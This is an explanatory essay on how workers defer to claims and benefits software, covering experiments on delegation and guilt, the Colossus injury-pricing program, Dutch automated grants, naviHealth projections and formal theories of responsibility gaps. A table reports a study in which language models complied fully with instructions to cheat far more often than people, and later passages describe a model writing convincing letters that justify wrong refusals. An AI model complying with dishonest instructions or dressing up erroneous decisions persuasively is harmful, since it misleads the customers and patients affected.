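Insurance workers more often receive a recommendation from a machine than delegate a task to one. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, a review of earlier research, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) distinguished four roles in which a machine might encourage wrongdoing: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. They worried more about partners and delegates, which let people profit from wrongdoing while still thinking well of themselves.

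Software that recommends refusing a claim acts as an adviser. The review describes a large experiment in which advice to break ethical rules for profit corrupted people equally whether it came from AI or a person. Consistent with this, Leib and colleagues later found that evaluators punished selfish people equally whichever adviser they had followed.

The table lists the direct comparisons between a person and a machine.

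| Study | Comparison | Measure | Did the machine differ from the human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Delegating to a player or a die | Punishment by the people harmed | Yes, the die shielded the delegator less |
| Feier and colleagues | Delegating to a participant or an algorithm that fails | Payment from the person affected | Possibly, the algorithm shielded the delegator more |
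| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Sharing a decision with a person or a computer | Own guilt | No significant difference |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Same | Own responsibility for the outcome | No significant difference |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Same | Selfish choices | No significant difference |
| *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* | Writing instructions for a person or a language model | Requests to misreport die rolls | No significant difference |
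| Same | Same | Income the writer meant to declare for tax | Yes, slightly lower for the machine |
| Same | Giving a person or a language model an instruction to cheat fully | Full compliance | Yes, much higher for the machine |
| Köbis and colleagues | Following dishonest advice from a person or AI | Breaking rules for profit | No difference |

### What carries over to an insurer's office

An adjuster usually has no say in whether her employer buys the software, does not write its instructions and gains nothing directly when a claim is wrongly refused. Each experiment differs from her situation. The people who delegated puzzles chose to do so but did not profit from the result. Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants could not choose their partners but could profit by acting selfishly, and the die-roll reporters could profit from every inflated number.

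The profit probably matters more than the choice. Someone about to cheat for extra money needs an excuse for greed, which a machine may provide. An adjuster who sends a refusal to avoid an argument with her examiner needs an excuse for giving in, and researchers have not tested whether a machine provides a better one than a colleague does. Her position is closer to the experiments if her bonus depends on keeping payments down.

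Kirchkamp and Strobel's result is the most relevant to the claims worker's feelings, because they measured guilt and assigned participants either a human or a computer partner. It gives no reason to expect that she would feel less guilty sharing a decision with software than with a human examiner. But their participants decided without seeing their partner's choice, whereas she opens a file that the system has already marked as refused. Kirchkamp and Strobel also told participants how often the computer would choose selfishly, though not what it would choose in their own case. If she cannot understand how a system works, she might find it easier to believe that its refusal rests on information she doesn't have.

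The results on vague goals apply better to the managers who set up the software. A manager can tell a model to "minimise unnecessary payments" without picturing any particular customer, but one who has to write "refuse burst pipes when the caller says 'leak'" can see the problem. The length-of-stay target that former naviHealth employees described was a similar instruction to staff, since it gave case managers a result and left them to find a way of reaching it. Labelling a setting "refuse more valid claims" might change what some managers choose, though an insurer is unlikely to do so.

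The human delegates in the die-roll study were in the position most like the adjuster's, because they received someone else's instruction and lost money if they disobeyed. Many of them refused, which suggests that people who carry out decisions are a check on those who give the orders. But they stood to lose at most 50 cents and never met the person giving the instruction. An employee who could lose her job would probably refuse less often, because her *c* and *d* in the model of overriding are much larger.

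Call-centre agents usually only announce decisions, which seems to protect their employers less than delegating the decision would. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told people how much money they would get. When there was room to shift the blame, people punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more if the spokesperson announced an unfair division than if the decision-maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute the extra punishment to the way spokespersons delivered the message.

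Software may not make the announcement easier to accept. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people judged unfair offers even less appropriate when a machine acting for somebody made them than when a human did. That finding concerns what people consider proper. Feier and colleagues found some leniency towards a person whose algorithm had made an honest mistake, so a customer might forgive a wrong calculation more readily than an unfair offer.

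Giving an agent a small choice can increase the blame she receives. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that people punished a powerless intermediary more when she could choose between two unfair outcomes than when the dictator chose one directly. They did not punish her more when she could only start a random draw. When agents cannot give refunds, a customer may therefore be angrier with one who can offer a $10 voucher or a free month than with one who can offer nothing.

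## How AI compares with scripts, rule books and older software

The experiments on guilt and blame mostly compared a machine with a person. But few insurance and call-centre workers decided freely before AI, because they already worked from scripts, manuals and rule-based software. If they deferred to those in the same way, AI did not cause the pattern, although it may have strengthened it.

### Refusals without software

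People can approve refusals with little thought even without a computer. Jude Odu, a health care technology specialist, began his career in UnitedHealthcare's appeals and denials department. In WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, he recalls nurses and a medical director discussing a case for "maybe 30 seconds" before the director said "Denied" and they moved to the next file. The nurses may have had doubts and deferred to the director, much as an adjuster defers to software. But Odu was not on the committee and does not say whether they had doubts, so his story is better evidence of haste than of deference.

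In the same interview, he says that before AI, a person had to look at a claim and its whole clinical context before an insurer refused it. Thirty seconds is hardly enough time for that, so his own recollection suggests that the human review AI supposedly replaced was sometimes a formality.

### Scripts and credit scores

A call-centre script works the same way on paper as on a screen. NaviHealth also gave case managers a script, a training document on how to answer nursing homes that resisted a discharge. It was meant to defend a figure from software, but the same words would have worked for one from a printed table of average stays.

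Credit scoring took decisions away from bank staff in a similar way. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze describes a bank that collects an applicant's details, requests a credit report and bases its decision on the score. He observes that this process could be essentially the same whether a person or a computer did it. An adviser who meets the applicant can help when something relevant lies outside the procedure. For example, a student with no credit history might qualify for a special offer, and she could tell an adviser that she is a student but couldn't tell an online form that doesn't ask. However, the adviser would need discretion to help her, because a clerk ordered to go by the score alone couldn't use that information either.

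Credit scores also combine features of rule-based systems and learned models. Their weights come from statistics on past borrowers, but the bank applies the score through a written cut-off that anyone can read.

### Colossus

Colossus, a program that puts a price on bodily injuries, is the closest predecessor of today's claims software. According to *Low Ball*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a government insurer in Australia commissioned the program in 1988 to reduce its claim payments. The report lists 32 US insurers that were using Colossus or had used it. Romano had been the top Colossus expert at Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, but he was writing for an advocacy group that campaigns against the way insurers use the program.

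Allstate introduced Colossus in 1995 and 1996. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which contains an agreement between Allstate and state regulators, calls it a "rule based program" and explains how it works. The adjuster enters detailed medical information about the injury, its treatment and likely outcome. About 10,000 rules, covering some 600 injury profiles, turn this into points for severity. A curve then converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, which mostly means pain and suffering. The adjuster types in the medical bills, the lost wages and the claimant's share of the fault, if any.

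The software's recommendation therefore depends heavily on what the adjuster enters. Romano and Hunter explain that a code meaning "resolved" produces a lower value than one meaning the patient still has complaints and will need treatment. If the adjuster decides that the claimant was 10% at fault, a $10,000 recommendation falls to $9,000. The adjuster could truthfully tell the claimant that the figure came from the computer, even though it depended on her choice of code.

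Insurers differed in how strictly they held adjusters to the range. At Allstate, an experienced colleague called an evaluation consultant set a range after talking to the adjuster, and the adjuster negotiated within it unless new information came up. The insurer Westfield took notes on its competitors' practices, and a lawsuit later made the notes public. They describe a "hammer" approach, in which adjusters had to use Colossus and stay within its range. At Ohio Casualty, only a manager could waive this requirement. Motorist Mutual let adjusters pay more with a supervisor's approval, and St. Paul left the decision to the adjuster but could run reports on who complied. These three companies used the same program, so the differences in how freely adjusters could depart from its range came from management.

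In 2009 regulators began examining Allstate's claims handling. Their contractor spent more than 8,500 hours on it, interviewed over 40 current and former employees, and analysed data on nearly two million claims. Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car-accident injury claims and settled more than 90% of those within the evaluation range. The regulators found no evidence of a rule requiring adjusters to settle near the program's value, and they did not identify "institutional issues involving underpayment".

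A figure above 90% without a formal rule may reflect strong deference, among other explanations. The consultant had usually seen the file, so staying within the range meant agreeing with a colleague as well as a program. If the ranges were accurate, most claims would have settled inside them anyway. The regulators could have tested this by reading individual files, but they considered that unnecessary and made no finding about whether any particular claimant received the right amount.

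According to Insurance Journal's *Allstate Settles Claims Software Complaint with States for $10M* (2010), Allstate agreed to pay 45 states $10 million. It admitted no wrongdoing, but promised to tell claimants that it might use the claims software Colossus and to give adjusters no incentives for settling above or below the software's valuation. Romano and Hunter object that the promise about incentives did not cover the adjusters' superiors, many of whom could earn bonuses. They add that the agreement mentions no review of what adjusters entered and that the examiners never contacted Romano.

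The vendor claimed in its marketing documents that insurers saved an average of 19.8% on claims. That alone doesn't show underpayment, since an insurer that had been paying too much would also save money. But a competitor claimed in a sales paper that the savings shrank over time, usually to between 1% and 7%, because adjusters learned which answers produced the settlement they wanted. It reported that many adjusters would say, "I know how to outsmart Colossus." The competitor had reason to exaggerate, because it was selling a product that recorded every attempt and could alert a supervisor when an adjuster ran the same claim eight or ten times. If its account is broadly right, many adjusters who seemed to follow the system were overriding it through the data they entered, and a count of settlements within the system's range would have missed them.

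### Officials who pressed a button

Public agencies had reached a similar position earlier, and *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened in the Dutch student grant system. Officials once had great freedom to judge each student personally. A department head who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student could pay for his own education. Officials sometimes gave women smaller grants on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes.

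The department began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for assessing students' applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. After that, a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

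Bovens and Zouridis describe a move from street-level bureaucracy, in which officials deal with people directly and have substantial discretion, to screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials work through a computer that leaves them little discretion. The screen-level official is an early example of a human in the loop who had little to do. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases, and discretion passes to the people who design the software. Bovens and Zouridis don't count how often officials rejected the computer's proposal, so their account is an informed description rather than a measurement.

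In a later review, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) acknowledge that officials kept some discretion because they could adjust the information they entered to get the result they wanted. The adjusters who got around Colossus did the same. Research on inspectors also found that software limited their freedom but did not remove it. However, a comparison of Australia and Denmark found that professionals felt more like administrators after automation.

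Officials also differ in how they present the computer to the public. *The Computer Says No!* (Wihlborg, Larsson and Hedström, 2016), a study of automated decisions in Swedish national agencies, suggests that an official can ally with either the system or the citizen. A call-centre agent sides with the system by reciting the reason code, or with the customer by explaining how to get round it. The title comes from a television sketch, retold on Örebro University's page for a related research project, *The computer says no!*, in which a receptionist insists that a girl who has come to have her tonsils out is booked for a hip replacement because that is what the computer shows.

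Older software did not always override workers' judgment. Ranerup, in *Digital Discretion*, cites a study of a Norwegian court where technology did not unduly influence decisions, partly because the cases were socially complex and the caseworkers were skilled advocates.

### Early warnings

Critics of computing raised parts of the problem long before language models. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand some decisions to computers even if computers could make them. A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which the Blog of the APA reproduces, says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision.

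An organisation can easily satisfy the IBM rule without achieving its purpose. At the Dutch grants office, an official made every decision by pressing a button. The rule is also stricter than it needs to be. Even if a computer cannot be held accountable, a company can answer for what its software does, as the tribunal in the Air Canada case held.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability, along with the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people have worked on a system. She proposed strict liability for software developers, meaning they would have to pay for the harm their products cause even if they did nothing wrong.

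### Reasons that no rule contains

AI may differ from these predecessors in several ways. The most familiar argument for a difference is that nobody can trace AI's answers to a written rule. Jenny Eriksson Lundström, a researcher quoted in Uppsala University's *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025), says rule-based systems make simple public decisions more transparent because they show how the result was reached. Goetze notes that even specialists cannot explain some outputs of learned models. He also says philosophers usually hold people responsible only if they controlled what they did and were in a position to know what they were doing, so a manager who installs an unexplainable model can plead ignorance more convincingly than one who wrote a rule.

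Colossus weakens this contrast, because rule-based software can also be opaque. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) quotes a New York official who said the program had been a "black box to regulators". An adjuster with a full caseload could not read 10,000 rules, just as she could not inspect a neural network. It may therefore make little difference to her whether the software has rules she cannot see or no rules at all.

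Regulators who gained access to Colossus, an older claims program, could examine its rules and the curve that converted points into dollars. With a learned model, access might give them only millions of numbers. They could still test the model from outside by changing one detail of a claim at a time. For example, they might find that replacing "gradual leak" with "burst pipe" turns a refusal into a payment.

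Some evidence suggests that opacity affects staff. For his master's thesis, *Of rules and trust*, Galdames (2023) interviewed officials at Chile's Institute of Social Services, which automates decisions on pensions and other benefits. Opaque algorithms, reduced discretion and unclear authority over the software led to blame avoidance within the organisation. Because these conditions were present together, the interviews cannot show how much opacity contributed. But officials who were highly aware of their own accountability favoured automation, the opposite of what Galdames had predicted. He suggests that strict evaluation and audits gave them a reason to trust the algorithms.

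### Explanations that sound right

Older systems also gave reasons. Zouridis and colleagues describe how Dutch agencies replaced officials' own explanations with standard blocks of text. Because the text is the same in every letter, a sceptical worker can see when it doesn't fit the case.

A language model can write a refusal letter for one homeowner. The letter might mention the kitchen floor, the date and the weekend away, and explain in good prose why the damage must have built up gradually. The cause code would still be wrong, but the letter would look as if somebody had considered the file. An examiner who checks whether the documents agree would find that the letter matches the others.

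The experiment in which a chatbot's suggestions shifted people's opinions makes this a serious possibility. However, the participants were writing, and the experiment did not compare the chatbot's prose with a fixed paragraph that reached the same conclusion. A well-written explanation might also expose an error that a reason code would hide. For example, if the letter states that the pipe had been leaking for weeks, the adjuster can check that against the plumber's invoice.

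### Decisions that need judgement

Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers can easily apply laws written as if/then rules, while laws that list interests for an official to weigh are harder to automate. They limit their claims to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases and leave open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

Colossus could already put a dollar value on pain using only rules and a curve, but Allstate's adjusters still had to assess fault, the credibility of witnesses and whether the accident had caused the injury. A language model will answer all of those questions, whether or not it answers them well. This is probably the clearest difference between AI and older software, because workers can defer only where a system gives them an answer.

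Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* that rules and learned models are both inflexible, since neither can reflect on an unfamiliar feature of a case at the moment of decision. They argue that people's discretion is then concentrated wherever the system leaves uncertainty. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly where maintenance workers gained unusual power because rules governed nearly everything in the factories except machine breakdowns, which only these workers could repair.

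Their argument is about systems that sort cases into categories. A language model can at least read a plumber's invoice that fits no menu option, which might have prevented the error in the kitchen-floor case. But using one would reduce adjusters' influence over unusual claims, where they have been hardest to replace, and fewer people would be in a position to notice if the model handled those claims badly.

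According to Uppsala University's article, Swedish authorities do not use fully automated AI-based decisions when they exercise public power. Other kinds of automated decisions are common in Sweden, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). The auditors found that automation usually made decisions more efficient and legally certain, but that agencies did too little to control and follow up the results.

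### Learning from past refusals

An AI model trained on an insurer's records may repeat the insurer's mistakes. Michelle Mello of Stanford University, quoted by Norman and Tahir in KFF Health News, warns that AI could "replicate a bad human system" because its training data come from that system. She also says that her team found "real positives".

The problem could be hard to remove because patients and doctors do not challenge most Medicare Advantage refusals. If an insurer trained a model on its final decisions, every wrongful refusal among them would count as a correct answer.

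Insurers could also adjust older tools using the tools' own results. Allstate retuned Colossus every 12 to 18 months by matching severity points to recent settlements. Romano and Hunter say that retuning is usually meant to set the top of the range at what the company actually paid, and that the bottom is typically 20% lower. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer has been paying $10,000 for a certain neck injury. It sets the top of the first range at $8,000, and adjusters settle on average halfway between top and bottom, at $7,200. The next retuning would then lower the top to $7,200.

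| Tuning | Bottom of range | Top of range | Average settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6,400 | $8,000 | $7,200 |
| Second | $5,760 | $7,200 | $6,480 |
| Third | $5,184 | $6,480 | $5,832 |

The insurer decided on a single cut of 20%, but by the third tuning it pays 42% less than it originally did. Nobody had to choose the later reductions, because each new range came from settlements that the previous range had already lowered.

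Higher settlements limited this loop in the real program, Colossus. Settlements above its range raised the next range, unless the insurer removed them from the sample, and adjusters who outsmarted Colossus fed higher figures back into it. The regulators found no improprieties in how Allstate chose claims for tuning. A learned model that decided claims without adjusters would lose that correction.

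People pass on bad habits too. According to Zouridis and colleagues, women received smaller grants from the Dutch grants office because of informal codes among the staff. These codes did not come from a computer, and a written rule setting equal amounts would have ended the practice.

### Systems that change

Workers learn a system's weaknesses by using it, and that knowledge goes out of date when the system changes. Colossus also changed: Allstate divided the country into 119 regions for tuning, and the new values applied to every claim entered afterwards. But an adjuster who knew how the prognosis codes affected the result could still use that knowledge after the dollar figures changed.

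An update to a language model can change its answers in ways that neither the vendor nor the insurer has listed. Even without an update, the model can word its answer differently when it receives the same file twice. An adjuster who found that last year's version misread plumbers' invoices may keep checking invoices after the problem has gone, and miss a new fault in how the model reads roofers' reports. First impressions of a system tend to last, so workers' trust in it may be out of date. To measure this effect, researchers would have to follow the same workers through an update and compare their errors before and after it.

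### Speed, volume and the missing worker

A committee that spends 30 seconds on each refusal could issue 120 an hour, or 3,600 at the rate alleged against Cigna's doctors, about one a second. Neither rate requires a learned model, and simple rules can go faster still. The Dutch tax authority receives about 11 million returns a year, and Zouridis and colleagues report that the computer decides some 90% of them. Fraud-risk rules pick out the rest for tax officials to handle. In 2014 computers also made 77% of the decisions on Dutch child benefit. Robodebt's averaging needed no learned model either.

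Decisions on traffic fines were automated even earlier. Under a Dutch system introduced in 1990, cameras photograph speeding cars and a central agency sends out the fines without anyone judging the case. Drivers can appeal to the public prosecutor, whose office is the first to consider the circumstances. At first, the agency left its telephone number off the fines because it did not want the public to contact it. The system was an accountability sink even though it did not use AI or have employees deflecting complaints.

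When software replaces the worker, most of the common view about workers no longer applies, because no adjuster is left to defer to the software's decisions or to feel guilty or relieved. The only remaining question is who answers for errors, and it concerns the designers and their managers.

AI can take over kinds of work that older software could not. Rule-based systems needed someone to turn a medical record or a photograph into codes, and that step gave workers their last chance to influence the result. A model that reads the record itself can remove that step. The Dutch agencies also kept help-desk staff and people who considered objections, and language models can now take over some of those conversations. A customer could then make a claim, be refused and complain without reaching anyone who might notice that the menu was wrong.

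The same capacity could make errors easier to find. Odu suggests using AI to audit every claim and flag procedures that an insurer refuses much more often in some postcodes than in others. But the insurer would have to want to find these refusals, even though correcting them would cost it money.

### An experiment that would isolate AI

The fairest test of AI's effect on workers would keep the task and the worker's discretion the same and change only whether the instruction comes from AI, a script, a rule book or older software. Comparing an office that uses AI with one that doesn't will not isolate that effect, because the offices will probably also differ in workload, discretion and targets.

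A new study could use the task from the hotel experiment, with participants answering the same 12 emails and choosing between the same two replies. The hotel would tell a third of them that an AI system trained on past emails had suggested the replies, a third that the replies came from a written guide, and a third that a manager had chosen them. Half of each group would have wide discretion and half very little. Everyone would see the same figure for how often the suggestions had been suitable in the past, so that different beliefs about accuracy could not explain the results.

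The researchers would count unfair replies and ask participants how far the outcome was their own doing, how guilty they felt and, separately, who should answer for the outcome. If AI makes people feel less responsible, participants with the AI label should report less responsibility than those with the written guide at the same level of discretion. If discretion is what matters, the groups with less discretion should feel less responsible with either source.

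Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far answers spread around their average), with the customary 5% limit on false alarms, researchers would need about 250 people in each of the two groups they compare. Testing whether losing discretion matters more with AI than with a guide means comparing two differences, which takes about 500 people in each group, or some 3,000 across six groups. That is more than five times as many as the two hotel studies analysed together.

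The hotel experiment varied discretion but not the source of the replies. Kirchkamp and Strobel, Leib and colleagues, and the Dutch experiments on public decisions compared a machine with a person and found little difference. None of these studies included a written rule. Galdames observes that most experiments in this field compare an algorithm with a human alternative, which may not match the choice that employees face. Together, the studies give more reason to expect an effect from discretion than from the AI label.

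However, a label would test only what people believe about AI. To test the effect of persuasive explanations, researchers would have to give participants the same wrong recommendation with only a code, a standard paragraph or an explanation written for the case, and count how many in each group corrected it.

An insurer that replaces rule-based software with a learned model could run a version of the test at work. For a few months, it could run both systems on every claim. When the two agreed, it could tell the adjuster, at random, that the recommendation came from the old system or the new one. Because both systems would have made the same recommendation, any difference in how often adjusters overrode it would come from their view of its source.

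## When following the system is justified and what the worker still owes

A worker who doubts a recommendation, whether it comes from AI or a rule book, has to decide whether to pass it on. Research on what workers do and feel cannot determine what she ought to do. Two invented cases help because the same excuse can be good in one and bad in the other.

In the first case, a customer returned a shirt three weeks ago and the shop owes her $20. The agent's screen shows the refund as paid, but it went to a card that had expired. The agent can't issue a second refund. She could ask the payments team to trace the first one, which takes six minutes. Instead, she tells the customer that the system shows the refund as complete and ends the call.

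In the second case, software predicts that a 79-year-old woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home. On day 15, a therapist notes that she still can't get out of bed without help and that she lives alone. Her case manager reads the note and could ask a supervisor for another week. But the case manager has almost used up her allowance of extra days, so she says nothing. The insurer stops paying on day 17, and the patient goes home because she can't afford $400 a day.

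### Arguments for following the system

The best argument for deference is accuracy. In the earlier claims example, always following the more accurate system produced fewer errors, except where the adjuster had evidence the system lacked. In the nursing case, the software made its projection before the therapist wrote her note, so its average accuracy is weak evidence that it was right about this patient.

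Accuracy also depends on which errors a company most wants to avoid. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives the example of a bank whose credit software is designed to reject risky borrowers, even if it also rejects some safe ones. Suppose one claims system makes 80 errors in 1,000 claims, all of them wrongful refusals, and another makes 100, of which 20 are wrongful refusals and 80 are mistaken payments. The first is more accurate but wrongly refuses four times as many customers. An adjuster who follows it because of its accuracy also accepts the insurer's choice of which errors to avoid, perhaps without knowing that anyone made that choice.

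The second argument for following the system is equal treatment, since a system can't favour polite callers. However, a rule can also treat customers alike when their cases differ. The online shop that counted its 30 days from the order date refused both a customer who had owned a lamp for four weeks and one who had owned a lamp for five days. Letting agents make exceptions could bring back favouritism, but if an exception required a document, such as a delivery record, every customer with that document could get it.

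The third argument for following the system is that the worker has a limited role. An agent doesn't know the company's budget or what fraud it has seen, and customers would not be better off if every agent made up her own refund policy. But a role can create duties as well as limit them. Susienka's examples are doctors and judges, who owe something to particular people because of the position they hold. A nurse case manager who has followed one patient for two weeks is closer to that position than an agent who speaks to a customer once. Limiting what either of them may decide also doesn't limit what she may report.

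Finally, it seems unfair to make low-paid staff bear the moral risk of a system they did not design, when they risk their jobs by fighting it and the savings go to someone else. But if they don't fight it, the harm falls on the customer, who had even less say in the design and may lose much more. The unfairness is a good reason to protect staff who object and to blame them only lightly when they keep quiet. It also limits how much a worker must risk for a stranger, but it hardly excuses her from doing a six-minute trace.

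### The worker's excuses

The refund agent has an excuse for not realising that the card had expired, because her screen didn't show it. But she knew that the customer had received nothing after three weeks, which was reason enough to ask for a trace.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use the drawing of straws to show when ignorance excuses someone. Alice hides a long and a short straw in her hand, and Bob draws the wrong one. He could have drawn the other, but he did not know which was which, so it would be odd to hold him responsible. On their account, temporary ignorance is a weaker excuse if the person knew she would learn what she needed while she could still act. A case manager may not know on day 10 whether a patient will be able to walk by day 17, but she knows she will be able to find out from the therapist's notes before then. If she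 does not read them, her ignorance no longer excuses her, unless her caseload left her no time to do so. In that case, whoever set the caseload could have foreseen that some notes would go unread.

The agent could truthfully say "I had no choice" about the second refund, but not about the trace. People who say this often mean that the alternative would have hurt them too much, and whether that excuses them depends on what the other person stood to lose. The agent let a customer lose $20 to avoid spending six minutes on a trace, which would have cost her employer $1.80 at $18 an hour and slightly worsened her average handling time.

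Whether the case manager has a good excuse depends on what would have happened to her if she had asked for the extra week. If it would have led only to an awkward meeting, she should have asked. If her managers had already put her on a performance plan and would have dismissed her for missing the target again, many people would forgive her for not asking. She could still have told the patient how to appeal, although according to Amber Lynch, that was also risky at naviHealth.

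A worker who says "someone else would have done it" is often guessing. Even if seven in ten agents would also have ended the call, the customer lost a three-in-ten chance of reaching one who would have traced the money. If everyone in a department relies on this excuse, it is true of each worker only because the others rely on it too.

The excuse that a colleague would have sent the same refusal may not remove a worker's responsibility, even when it is true. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who decides for his own reasons to do something, unaware that somebody else is ready to force him if he hesitates. He could not have avoided doing it, but he seems fully responsible because the other person never stepped in. The colleague likewise played no part in the refusal, so the worker's responsibility doesn't pass to her.

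"It was not my decision" is the excuse closest to what Bandura called displacement of responsibility. It fails when the process needed the worker to act or stay silent, or when she supplied the information that produced the answer, as adjusters did when they chose codes for Colossus. The refund agent did not decide where the money went, but she decided to tell the customer that the matter was closed. In the nursing case, the software only projected a date, and the case manager let it take effect.

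A company's account of its software can also undermine workers' excuse that the software made the decision. If nH Predict does not decide coverage, as UnitedHealth maintains, then a person made each decision to end payment. A case manager there could still say that a physician made the decision.

### Who could have prevented the outcome

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines responsibility for group decisions precisely enough to apply it to a chain of people. A person is "counterfactually responsible" for an outcome if, at some point before it, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if two or more people can be responsible for the same outcome. This kind of diffusion depends only on the rules of the procedure, unlike Bandura's, which is a feeling that one's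 own share of responsibility has shrunk.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) treats a party as responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome alone. It gives an example of each of two ways a procedure can go wrong. In the first, diffusion, more than one party is responsible. Two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. If both do, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. In the second, a responsibility gap, no one is responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses first, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could not have saved the prisoner alone because the governor might have refused. If the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither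 is responsible.

The nursing case can be written as a similar procedure. If the software projects a longer stay, payment continues. Otherwise the case manager may ask for an extension, which the supervisor grants or refuses. If payment is about to end, the patient may appeal to a reviewer, whose decision is final. Payment can therefore end in four ways, since either the case manager doesn't ask for an extension or the supervisor refuses one, and the patient then either doesn't appeal or loses the appeal.

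| What happened | People who could have prevented it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager did not ask, patient did not appeal | None | Gap |
| Case manager asked, supervisor refused, patient did not appeal | Supervisor | One person responsible |
| Case manager did not ask, patient appealed, reviewer upheld the ending | Reviewer | One person responsible |
| Case manager asked, supervisor refused, patient appealed, reviewer upheld the ending | Supervisor and reviewer | Diffusion |

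Neither the case manager nor the patient appears in the second column, because someone else could always have refused their requests. The definition seems right about the patient but is too lenient towards the case manager. If the supervisor grants six requests in ten, the case manager's silence deprived the patient of a 60% chance of another week. The definition excludes this loss because it counts only strategies that are certain to work.

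Jiang and Naumov mention a rival idea called "seeing to it", under which a person is responsible for an outcome if her own action guaranteed it. By saying nothing, the case manager guaranteed that her supervisor would not grant an extension, so under this idea she would be responsible for that outcome.

The table also supports a modest duty to ask. The invented case belongs in the first row, where nobody is responsible. The case manager couldn't settle it herself, but if she had asked, it would have moved to the second row, and someone with the power to continue the care would have had to decide.

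The software could have prevented the outcome in all four rows by projecting a longer stay, so it would be responsible under the definition if it counted as an agent. Naumov and Tao distinguish two uses of "responsibility gap". In one, the agent that would normally be responsible lacks moral agency, as a child or a machine may. In the other, the procedure leaves no single agent responsible. In the first row, only the software could have guaranteed a different result, and nobody can sensibly blame a machine. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers.

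Closing such a gap requires concentrating power. Naumov and Tao prove that, if everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps only if every possible path includes a point where one participant can guarantee either result. They call this an "elected dictatorship". They also prove that, when people act in turn, any procedure without diffusion must have the same feature. If the insurer automatically sent every planned ending to the reviewer, the reviewer would be responsible in the first row, but the supervisor and the reviewer would both be responsible in the second, so closing the gap would create some diffusion.

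These results cover formal powers but not the difficulty or risk of using them. A reviewer with two minutes per file counts as responsible even if she can't read the file in that time. The definition also treats a supervisor who would lose her job for granting an extension the same as one who would face no penalty.

Researchers in this field trace the definition to the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt formulated this principle in order to reject it, using the example of a man who acts by his own choice while someone stands ready to force him to do the same thing. The definition therefore identifies who had the power to change an outcome, which is useful for redesigning a procedure, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame.

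### Whether relief from guilt is a benefit

Relief from guilt is good for a worker who could not have prevented a wrong decision and did what she could about it, because her guilt would be misplaced and would not help the patient. But when she could have helped and did not, relief benefits her and harms the patient. A case manager who feels no guilt has less reason to call the patient on day 18 and help her appeal, or to speak up for the next patient.

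Guilt doesn't always lead to action, though. The Robodebt employee who accepted callers' abuse out of shame had stopped questioning decisions, so the guilt apparently didn't help the callers.

In his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that no bystander feels, because he is the one who did it, and he may want to make amends. Williams called this feeling, which falls between guilt and ordinary regret, agent-regret. He thought people were right to try to comfort the driver, but would have doubts about a driver who accepted the comfort too easily.

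A case manager is in a somewhat similar position if she asked for the extension, her supervisor refused, and she then had to tell the patient. If she said "it's nothing to do with me" and meant it, we might think less of her, even though she did all she could.

Williams's driver had one accident, but a call-centre agent who passes on 40 refusals a day passes on 9,000 in a working year of 225 days. If 8% are wrong, she has 720 occasions for agent-regret, and she usually can't tell which calls they were. Nobody could bear that much regret for long, and an employer that expected her to would be asking her to suffer for its own decisions.

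Susienka thinks the person affected by a decision also has a claim. She starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls "recognition respect", the respect people deserve simply as human beings. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, Susienka argues that this person deserves a decision from somebody who understands what it means for their life, endorses the decision and feels its weight. Someone who only reads out a machine's answer neither endorses the decision nor feels its weight, even if the answer is correct.

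In addition to her concern about errors, she objects that a statistical system judges people by their resemblance to others, when each deserves a judgement about their own case. The same objection could be made to the script that naviHealth gave its staff for defending projections. She adds that people who have to apply a rule to someone in front of them keep asking whether the rule is right.

One reply is that feeling the weight of a decision doesn't improve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses who study every case and talk to every patient wrongly end 15 stays in 100, and that software wrongly ends eight. If the insurer relies on the nurses, all 100 patients receive Susienka's kind of respect, but seven more of them lose care they need. Most patients would probably choose the software. They also can't see whether anyone felt the weight of the decision, and a language model can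 write a letter that sounds as if someone did.

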